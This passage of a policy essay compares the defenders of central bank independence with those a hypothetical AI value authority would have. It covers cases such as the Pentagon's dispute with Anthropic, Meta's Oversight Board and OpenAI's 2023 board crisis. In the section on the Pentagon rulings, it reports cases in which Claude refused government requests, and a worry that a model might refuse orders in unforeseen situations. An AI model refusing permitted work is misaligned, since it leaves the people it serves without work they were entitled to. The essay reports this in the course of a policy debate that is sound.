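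The futures show what investors expected, not whether the Fed gave in. Bianchi and colleagues address this with a statistical model of the wider economy, in which monetary policy loosened after the tweets. They also looked at three earlier attacks. Interest rates fell considerably after Presidents Johnson and Reagan criticised the Fed in public. Rates did not visibly change after a Treasury official conveyed President George H. W. Bush's discontent, and transcripts of its meetings suggest that the Fed wanted to demonstrate its independence. A public attack can therefore make a central bank less willing to do what the government wants.

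### Presidents' meetings with the Fed and later prices

Most presidents before Trump applied pressure in private. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of these contacts, and Bill Clinton had six.

A president may call the Fed's chairman for advice in a recession, so the number of contacts does not measure pressure. Drechsel therefore uses one episode in which the motive is fairly clear. Nixon wanted a strong economy for the 1972 election, and he met Fed chairman Arthur Burns 34 times in the second half of 1971. In his secret recordings, Nixon discusses how far he can push Burns to increase the money supply. Burns's colleagues thought policy was too loose. Before the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's rate-setting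 committee under Burns were for tighter policy, compared with five of 17 afterwards.

Drechsel uses a statistical model to look for quarters in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices rose, and he assumes that political pressure was the main reason contacts jumped in late 1971. He estimates that pressure amounting to ten extra contacts in a quarter raises the price level by about 4% after several years. His main result is that pressure at half of Nixon's rate for six months, or 17 contacts, raises the price level by about 7% after a decade. Output does not rise, so the president gets inflation without the economic boom he wanted.

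The model assumes that prices rise at first, so the estimates add only how large and lasting the rise becomes. The result also depends heavily on Nixon, although Drechsel gets similar estimates when he adds Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. Robert Hetzel, a historian of the Fed, acknowledges Nixon's pressure but argues that Burns thought inflation came from causes such as the power of trade unions, in which case he may have needed little persuading. Counting contacts is also a poor way to measure more recent pressure. Trump had only nine recorded contacts with the Fed's chairman in his first term, but he also pressured the Fed publicly in his tweets.

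A price level 7% higher after ten years means roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra inflation a year. Few voters would notice that, and fewer would connect it with meetings held years earlier. Voters are therefore a better defence against a repeat of a famous disaster than against moderate pressure. The best evidence that memory matters concerns central bankers rather than voters. In a 2021 study, Ulrike Malmendier and colleagues found that central bankers' personal experience of inflation influences the policies they favour.

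### Governors appointed for political reasons

Turnover rates reveal little about why central bank governors leave. *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence* (Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell, 2026) uses news reports to classify 132 changes of governor at 28 central banks between 2000 and 2024. It counts a change as political if the government forced the governor out or chose the successor for political reasons. By that measure, 38% of the changes were political. The share was nearly half in emerging markets and 13% in advanced economies.

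After a political change, short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose. Growth also increased for a while, whereas Drechsel found no such increase in the United States. If the finding about growth is right, a government benefits before most of the harm arrives, which makes the method tempting before an election. Trust in the bank also suffered. When inflation came in one percentage point higher than forecasters expected, they raised their forecast for the following year by 0.79 points under politically appointed governors and by 0.36 under others.

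The damage was greatest when the new governor held unorthodox views, such as a willingness to finance the government. Long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage points in the two years after such appointments, but did not change after political appointments of orthodox governors. However, Bolhuis and colleagues judged whether governors were orthodox from articles covering their whole terms, so a governor whose policies had caused inflation may have been more likely to count as unorthodox.

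Deciding which appointments and departures are political also takes judgement. The study includes Argentina's choice in 2023 of an ally of the incoming economy minister, although the new government wanted to resolve the country's debts, not to have cheap money before an election. It excludes the departure of Turkey's governor in 2024, which it attributes to a personal scandal. An earlier study it cites, by Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu, supports the basic distinction. That study found that early removals and the appointment of government allies raised inflation, while routine changes at the end of a term did not.

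Neither study suggests that a strong statute is enough. Bolhuis and colleagues found no relationship between a bank's legal independence and the share of its governor changes that were political. Vasso Ioannidou and others even found that reforms strengthening a bank's independence were associated with more political appointments. One likely reason is that politicians who can't instruct a governor have more reason to choose one carefully.

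### The financial sector as a defender

In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), the economist Adam Posen argued that central bank independence lasts where a powerful group wants low inflation, usually the financial sector. A bank that has made a 20-year loan at a fixed 4% loses if inflation rises to 6%, because the repayments will buy less than the money it lent. Banks also have the money and organisation to lobby politicians. On this view, a strong financial sector produces both low inflation and an independent central bank, so a country that passes a law making its central bank independent gets little benefit without such a lobby.

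Posen's theory fits the weak relationship between law and practice, but it is hard to test because nobody can directly observe how strongly a country's banks oppose inflation. Banks' interests also vary. The rise in share prices after Trump's tweets suggests that many investors like low interest rates, at least for a time.

Support from banks can also hurt a central bank. Andrew Jackson attacked the Second Bank of the United States as a tool of the rich, and that accusation is easier to make when financiers are a central bank's loudest supporters. Confidence in central banks fell around the world after the 2008 financial crisis. A governor who answers a populist by pointing to nervous bond traders may lose voters' support even while calming the traders.

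### Foreign governments, lenders and treaties

A lender can require a government to respect its central bank's independence, as the IMF did in Turkey after 2001. Lenders have far less influence over a country that does not need a loan. In July 2025, while Trump was pressing Jerome Powell to cut rates, the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, called central bank independence "a core plank for macroeconomic stability". Business Day's *IMF warns loss of central bank independence could trigger instability* (2025) notes that he did not mention the Fed specifically.

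Treaties can also protect central bank governors from removal by their own countries. In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the central bank's governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from carrying out his duties while it investigated him for bribery, which he denied. Under EU treaty rules, a member state may remove its central bank governor only for serious misconduct or because he no longer meets the conditions for the job. Both the governor and the European Central Bank (ECB) can challenge a removal directly before the EU's Court of Justice, and both did. In *Rimšēvičs v Latvia*, decided on 26 February 2019, the Court annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct, without deciding whether he had taken a bribe.

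The Court could cancel the Latvian decision itself. In the case of Hungary's data protection supervisor, András Jóri, it could only declare that Hungary had broken EU law, and Hungary never reinstated him. A euro area governor has this stronger protection partly because he also helps set interest rates for the other euro countries. Their governments therefore have a direct interest in his independence, and they agreed to the protection in advance.

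### What an AI value authority would lack

An AI value authority would have potential allies too, but each has a reason to stay out of a fight or change sides.

| Defender of a central bank | Nearest equivalent for an AI value authority | Why it might not help |
|---|---|---|
| Investors in bonds and currency | Shareholders in AI companies | They care about profits, which a politically motivated rule could raise |
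| Banks and other lenders | AI developers | The authority regulates them, and the government can offer them contracts |
| Foreign central banks, lenders and the EU treaties | Foreign regulators | They may want AI systems to follow different values |
| Voters who remember inflation | Users and professional bodies | Most have an interest in only a few of the decisions |

The authority's mistakes would not show up in market prices each day. If a government pressed it to make AI systems try to dissuade terminally ill people who ask about assisted dying, no bond would lose value, and AI companies' share prices would probably not move. A patient who received the new answer might not know that the systems had answered differently a month earlier.

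Almost everyone in Turkey could agree that 85% inflation was bad, whatever they thought of the president. But if AI systems began discouraging assisted dying because the government demanded it, people who wanted that change would not see it as a mistake and would have little reason to object to the government's demand.

Having the same allies for each decision matters more than having many. Investors don't value a central bank's independence for its own sake, but they want low inflation from one decision to the next, so they have a reason to defend the bank each time. An AI value authority's supporters would change with the subject. A doctors' association might defend the authority's rule on painkiller doses and then split over assisted dying. A religious charity might oppose the painkiller rule and support the one on assisted dying.

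The authority would also struggle to prove that it had not given in to the government. Bolhuis and colleagues cite work showing that households infer that a government controls the central bank when interest rates match its demands too closely. A central bank can answer this suspicion by bringing inflation down, but an AI value authority would have no comparable result to point to. The government's opponents could therefore reasonably suspect pressure whenever the authority made a decision the government liked.

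AI developers would probably be the authority's most powerful allies and also its most awkward ones. If it depended on them for protection, it would invite the charge that it wrote their rules to suit them. A central bank has a similar problem because it supervises commercial banks, but it can say that low inflation helps everyone who uses money. Help from foreign regulators would let a populist say that foreigners were deciding what his country's citizens may hear.

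### Where defenders could come from

AI companies might still defend the authority to keep the rules stable. A company that sells a medical assistant to hospitals has to retest it whenever the rules change, so it may prefer a rule it dislikes to one that changes after every election, and may support the authority even after losing a decision. But a captured regulator can also provide stable rules while the same party remains in power, as Hungary's Media Council did for more than a decade. The companies' interest in stability would therefore help the authority most when governments change often.

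Outside researchers could also make political interference easier to see by asking each widely used AI system the same thousand questions every day and publishing any changes in the answers. If answers about a disputed election changed two days after a minister demanded it, the timing would be evidence of pressure, much as the timing of Trump's tweets was for Bianchi and colleagues. The timing would not show which answer was right, but people who disagree about that might still agree that a minister should not choose the answer in secret. Researchers could also count some harms directly, such as poisonings after a change to the painkiller rule, which would make the authority's more technical decisions easier to defend.

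Central banks did not always have strong defenders either. The inflation of the 1970s helped build support for a more independent Fed, and Gourinchas calls the importance of independence one of the "hard-learnt lessons of the last 40 years". A scandal over politically altered AI answers could build support for an AI value authority in a similar way. The authority would have to survive without that support until then, unless the scandal came before its founding.

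Political parties may be the most promising allies. A party that expects to lose power eventually has a reason to prefer a neutral authority to one its opponents will control. Binder's finding that governments press central banks more often where electoral competition is weak is consistent with this reasoning. By the same reasoning, an AI value authority would have the fewest defenders under a government that did not expect to lose.

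## Political pressure on those who already shape AI systems' values

No country has an AI value authority. For now, AI companies decide what values their systems follow, through training and through the limits they put in customer contracts. A few technology companies have set up trusts or boards to supervise these decisions, and governments influence the decisions by giving advice, making laws and buying AI systems. Since 2023, several of these decision-makers have come under pressure from presidents, investors or their own employees.

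### The Register of Copyrights

As US Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter directs the Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, and advises Congress on copyright law. AI companies train their systems on huge numbers of books, articles and pictures, often without paying for them. In May 2025 her office released a report suggesting that companies would probably need licences for some of this material. The report was not binding, but legislators and judges could cite it against the companies. The Trump administration dismissed Perlmutter the next day.

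Whether it did so because of the report is disputed. *Library of Congress official Trump tried to fire can keep her job* (Fritze, 2026) reports that Perlmutter's lawsuit claims Trump disagreed with the report's conclusions. The timing supports her, but Trump had dismissed her superior, the Librarian of Congress Carla Hayden, the day before the report came out, so he may simply have wanted control of the whole library. The office released the report as a "pre-publication version" and may have hurried it out because its staff expected more dismissals. No court has ruled on the motive.

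The law lets the librarian, not the president, remove the register, so the administration went through the librarian's office. Trump named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general and his former private lawyer, as acting librarian, but library officials refused to recognise the appointment.

A district judge declined to keep Perlmutter in office during her lawsuit, but in September 2025 a divided appeals court temporarily overruled him. According to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*, two of the three appeals judges thought that the register belongs to the legislative branch, that only a librarian confirmed by the Senate can remove her, and that Blanche's appointment was probably unlawful. Judge Florence Pan compared the dismissal to a president trying to fire a judge's law clerk. The administration replied that the register also performs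 executive functions, such as meeting foreign governments about copyright.

On 30 June 2026, the day after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court refused to let Perlmutter's removal take effect while the case continued, but said this was not a ruling on the merits. She has so far done better than the dismissed FTC commissioners, partly because her main job is to advise Congress, while theirs was to enforce laws against companies.

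Her position is still insecure. Moreno (2026) reports in *Copyright Chief Firing Fight Paused Over Pending Legislation* that the district judge paused the case in September because of a bill that would let the president appoint the office's leader. If Congress passes it, Trump could gain the control over the office that he failed to get by firing her. Lidgett (2026) reports in *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* that on 1 October the administration asked the appeals court to let it remove her in the meantime, arguing that the ruling in favour of Lisa Cook does not help her case.

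### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directly concerns the values of AI systems but applies only to the large language models that federal agencies buy. The order states that one company's model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures of them, and attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy.

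Agencies may now buy only models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas"; the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

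The last exception makes the order milder than its title. A company can comply by publishing the instructions and specifications that shape its model's answers, without revealing the model's internal parameters. The White House budget office kept this approach in its December 2025 guidance, which told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to collect documents from suppliers, including acceptable-use rules and a description of the model. Agencies also had to give users a way to report answers that broke the principles. If a supplier fails to correct a breach in reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system.

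Some AI companies presented themselves as already complying with the order. OpenAI said that its work on objectivity made ChatGPT consistent with it. In October 2025 the company published a test of political bias that used about 500 questions, and reported that its newest models showed about 30% less bias than the previous ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, released its own test a month later, in an announcement that did not mention the order. Anthropic gave several models paired requests from opposite political sides, such as one to argue for a policy and one to argue against it, and compared how fully the models answered each.

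These tests do not show that the order changed any model. The companies had commercial reasons to avoid seeming partisan, and both had worked on the problem before July 2025. Voters of any party may also reasonably want public servants to use neutral tools. The order's weakness is that the government decides what counts as neutral, and the order names a dogma from only one side. A company that wants to keep federal customers has to consider how the current administration would classify an answer about, say, gender identity. If it uses one model for all its customers, the public also receives any answers it adjusts.

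### The Pentagon's demand on Anthropic

The Pentagon went further when Anthropic refused its terms, trying to stop other companies from dealing with the developer. It had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contracts permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could kill without a human deciding each attack. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see in detail how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

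In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

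Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let someone disrupt or spy on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Claude endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

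Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He then issued formal designations under two laws.

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objected to a supplier embedding its product in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Nobody elected Amodei, and Congress could prohibit the surveillance he feared. This is the majoritarian complaint about central banks and courts, applied to a company with no statutory authority.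 The argument supports buying from another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to make easier, but it is much weaker as a reason to tell a defence contractor not to use Claude in its civilian work.

### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because each law had its own route of appeal. The courts reached opposite results within a month.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
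| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Final ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | A permanent injunction against the first designation | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' work for it |

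Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum, completed after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government first said that Anthropic might secretly interfere with Claude after delivering it, then abandoned that claim. Its remaining reason was that it could not "trust" a company that attacked it in the press. Lin doubted this too, because the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic immediately after calling the company a risk. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

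The Washington court had already refused in April to suspend the second designation, comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

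On this view, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. The court also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later fixed them. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version instead of the government version.

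This reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and can all release updates. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that a law associated with hostile suppliers could now cover American companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction is sensible, because a buyer can plan around a limit it has read in the contract, but not around secret sabotage. A general might still worry that a model from an honest developer would refuse an order in an unforeseen situation.

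On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before carrying out the review the law requires, and that developers would stop adopting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive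 in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic kept its two limits, but they matter less to the military if it uses other companies' models. By 11 September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). However, Lin noted that the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in several sensitive areas.

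### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what people may post. The Board is the best-known attempt by a technology company to give an outside body binding power over contested questions of speech, though it does not deal mainly with AI. Users can appeal to it when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and Meta can refer cases too. Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post unless doing so would break the law. It must reply to the Board's recommendations on general policy, but it can reject them.

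Meta funded the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, with $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022, so it cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decided a case. These rules protect the Board well when it judges individual posts, but Meta still writes the policies and decides whether to add money when the trust runs low.

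On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump's second inauguration, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Users could now, for example, call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Republicans had accused Meta for years of censoring conservatives, and Trump had threatened its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with prison. Meta was also about to face trial in an FTC competition case. Zuckerberg described the election as a cultural tipping point towards free speech. When a reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to Trump's threats, he answered "probably". Before the election, Zuckerberg had publicly regretted some of Meta's restrictions, so he may also have wanted the change for his own reasons.

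Meta changed the rules for billions of users without asking the Board, which had no power to stop or delay the new policy. In April 2025 the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights, and recommended that Meta study that effect. The same day, it overruled Meta on three posts about anti-immigrant riots in Britain and ordered their removal. No politician had to attack the Board's members, money or founding rules, because Meta had kept the power to change the rules for itself.

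### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had clear legal authority to dismiss him without the consent of investors, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any employees who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis put at risk, though many also admired Altman or resented how little the board had explained. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board. A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's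 conduct had not required his dismissal.

The pressure came from employees and investors rather than politicians, but it exposed a weakness that a government could also exploit. The board's rules fully protected it on paper, yet it lost within a week. It could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the staff, and without them it would have controlled very little.

OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the company's shares and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. A foundation committee can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. At the time of the change, however, all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were unlikely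 to overrule the board's decisions.

The attorneys general can enforce the commitments they obtained, which gives the foundation outside support that the 2023 board lacked. But they are elected politicians who could agree to weaker terms. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked them to modify the agreement.

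### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic, existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, says that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust can influence how Claude answers only by choosing directors, who supervise the managers who decide.

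Under the terms described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. The paper calls this power a "failsafe" for stockholders. It protects them against trustees who behave foolishly, but it also lets them remove a check that costs them money.

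Under the 2026 filing, the seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, through a single special share held by a company they own. This lets them elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder who remains at Anthropic has one vote on how to use this share. The arrangement makes it hard for outside investors to take over Anthropic, which shields the company's stated mission from market pressure.

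Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing Anthropic's founders and employees together to overrule the trustees of its trust. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards. If he is right, the trust is weakest in the years when the founders will make most of the early decisions about Claude's values. The trustees would also struggle to remove directors who had given way to a government if the founders and staff supported that decision.

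Anthropic's trust has not publicly faced a test like OpenAI's in 2023. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon under Amodei's leadership, and the record of that dispute contains no sign that the trustees had to force him to do so. His refusal is therefore evidence about the company's managers, but it is little evidence of whether the trust would resist if the managers wanted to accept the government's terms.

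### Purchasing power and ownership as routes of attack

A government can use its purchasing power to press a developer without removing anyone or changing a law. It can offer a contract on its own terms and let the developer accept or refuse. Courts protect the developer much less than they protect an official with a fixed term, because a customer may normally choose what to buy. Even Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

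How well a developer can resist depends on how much of its revenue the government controls. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small sum for a company expecting a stock-market value of about $1.5 trillion by October 2026 (The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*). But Anthropic told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The larger threat came from Hegseth's attempt to make thousands of private contractors choose between Claude and the Pentagon. A smaller developer, or one whose other customers mostly work for the government, would probably have given in. The government also has less need to persuade any one developer when its competitors will accept the terms.

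A politician who wants different values in an AI system can press the company's owners or founders, for example by threatening a lawsuit or offering to approve a merger, and never mention its supposedly independent board. Meta's owner could change its policies without the Oversight Board's agreement, and stockholders or founders may be able to overrule Anthropic's trust. The public may not be able to tell whether the owner gave in or had wanted the change anyway, as with Zuckerberg in January 2025.

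None of these cases involved a public body with binding authority over the values of AI systems. Perlmutter held public office but could only advise. Meta's Oversight Board could bind the company on individual posts, and the trust and the foundation choose directors for the companies that created them. The cases are good evidence of how governments and owners apply pressure, but they cannot show whether voters, courts or companies would defend an authority that a legislature had created to decide AI systems' values.

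## How an AI value authority would fare against the same attacks

Since 2010, governments with very different numbers of votes have attacked insulated bodies, and the votes alone do not predict what happened.

| Body or official | Attacker's votes | Lever | Main defenders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary's Constitutional Court, 2010–13 | Two-thirds of parliament | Added seats, constitutional amendments | Its own judges | Captured |
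| Hungary's data protection supervisor, 2011 | Two-thirds of parliament | A new office with a new name | European Commission, EU Court of Justice | Removed; won the case but not the job |
| Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, 2015–16 | Ordinary majority and the president | Disputed appointments, unpublished rulings | Its own judges | Captured |
| Poland's Supreme Court judges, 2018 | Ordinary majority and the president | Lower retirement age | European Commission, EU Court of Justice | Government gave way within six months |
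| Turkey's central bank governors, 2019–21 | None needed | Dismissal by the president | Investors | Three dismissed |
| Poland's central bank governor, 2024–26 | Ordinary majority without the president | Threat of trial | Constitutional Tribunal, European Central Bank | Still in office |
| US regulatory commissioners, 2025–26 | None sought | Dismissal by the president | Lower courts | Dismissed; protection struck down |
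| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2025–26 | None sought | Money and staff | Staff union, states, lower courts | Open but smaller |
| Lisa Cook of the Federal Reserve, 2025–26 | None sought | Accusation of fraud | Supreme Court | Still in office |
| Hungary's president and five judges, 2026 | Two-thirds of parliament | Constitutional amendment | Fidesz, in opposition | Removed |

The attackers mostly looked for the protection that was easiest to remove and left the others alone. The outcome depended heavily on who held the post while the dispute went on. Court orders protected Poland's Supreme Court judges, Cook and the American bureau's staff during their lawsuits. Hungary's data protection supervisor had no such order, and the US Supreme Court suspended the one protecting Rebecca Slaughter of the FTC.

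The cases differ most in who came to the official's defence. An AI value authority could not count on investors to defend it, so it would depend on courts and its founding law.

### Proposals for public bodies over AI

Anthropic's "constitutional AI" method sets a model's values directly by training it to follow a list of principles that the company writes. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), the law professor Gilad Abiri proposes that citizens write the list instead.

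He borrows the procedure from research on how countries write constitutions. After a public education campaign, people propose principles through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts, policymakers and stakeholders then drafts the text, largely in private so that its members can bargain and compromise. Finally, the public or an elected body ratifies it. Developers would have to train every model above a certain size or capability on this constitution, whether a government or a company ran the model. An AI Court would hear complaints that a system had broken a principle, and developers would use its rulings as examples when training later models.

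Abiri leaves two large problems open. Developers may refuse to adapt their models to each country's constitution, and small countries may be unable to force them to. In the United States, a court might also treat the training requirement as compelled speech, like the mandatory school flag salute that the Supreme Court struck down in 1943. He counters with the Court's 1969 decision upholding the fairness doctrine, which made broadcasters cover opposing views. But that decision relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, a limit AI companies don't face.

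In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) thinks public authorship is worth the trouble because people subject to a system may ask what right anyone had to choose its objectives, even when it works well. He would therefore place the rules in institutions that people already recognise, such as legislatures, agencies and professional bodies, and would require published reasons and a right to challenge decisions. This may make people more willing to accept an authority, but it does not insulate it from politics. A constitution that the public regularly renews will change with public opinion, and elected politicians control several of the institutions he names.

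California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, provides only for safety checks. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems, but no developer has to hire one. From 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Neither law covers what an AI system should tell a user about a moral question.

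CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early, stronger version of the bill would have let private organisations certify AI models. If a certified model then injured somebody, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. Legislators dropped both the presumption and the commission before the state senate gave its final approval, by 37 votes to none. Under the final version, an audit can still serve as evidence in a lawsuit, but it does not settle the case.

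A safety body can still end up judging values. The early version of SB 813 listed "malign persuasion" among the risks that certifiers had to address, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Somebody would have had to decide whether an AI system that talks a user out of an abortion is engaging in malign persuasion.

The final law also gives a hostile state government an easy way to attack auditors. The agency will write the procedures for suspending an auditor's designation, and it must consider, among other grounds, conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's "integrity, objectivity, or competence". A government has little reason to use this power while audits are voluntary. But on 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to work faster and raised the possibility of placing designated auditors inside the leading AI companies. If that happens, control over who receives a designation will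 matter much more.

### A rule about abortion

Suppose an AI value authority requires widely used AI systems that answer questions about abortion to state the law where the user lives, describe methods and medical risks accurately, and explain the main moral positions without recommending one. A new government then takes office and wants the systems to discourage abortion. A government that wanted them to help users get around a ban could attack the authority in the same ways. How the dispute develops depends on who founded the authority.

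### A US federal commission

Congress could create a five-member commission with staggered terms, protection from removal without cause, and the power to fine developers. The removal protection would almost certainly fail the Supreme Court's test in *Trump v. Slaughter*, because imposing binding rules on developers would count as executive power.

The new president's easiest attack would be to stop enforcement. Without a vote in Congress, he could order the commissioners not to fine anybody under the abortion rule and dismiss those who refused. Formal repeal would take longer, because an agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments. But developers would have little reason to follow a rule that nobody enforced. Once the Senate had confirmed enough new commissioners, they could adopt the opposite rule and fine developers who still followed the old one.

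The Senate could refuse to confirm the president's nominees, and developers could challenge the new rule as compelled speech. But the speech argument would work about as well against the original rule, so the commission's supporters could not use it without putting that rule at risk. The design would probably fail as soon as the president used his power to dismiss commissioners.

Congress could at least stop the president from inheriting the commission's powers. When the Court strikes down for-cause protection, it usually keeps the rest of the law, unless Congress would have preferred no agency at all to one the president controls. Congress could state that preference in the law, so that the commission's powers would end if its members lost their protection. But a president could then close the commission by dismissing one member and winning the resulting lawsuit.

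An advisory council might keep its protection. The Court contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can assist Congress without being executive. It also mentioned that Congress has chartered the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists, none of which the president runs. The council could therefore publish recommended answers about abortion and test AI systems against them. The new government could ignore the council and buy systems that gave other answers. Developers that wanted federal contracts would then have more reason to follow the government than the council.

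Private lawsuits could give the advice some force, as in the early version of SB 813, and a president cannot drop a case brought by somebody else. Lawsuits would work better for safety than for values. A patient who takes a dangerous dose because an AI system recommended it has an injury a court can compensate, but a person who dislikes an answer about abortion usually does not. If a standard largely decided who won in court, a judge might start to treat it as a binding rule.

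### A founding-era precedent

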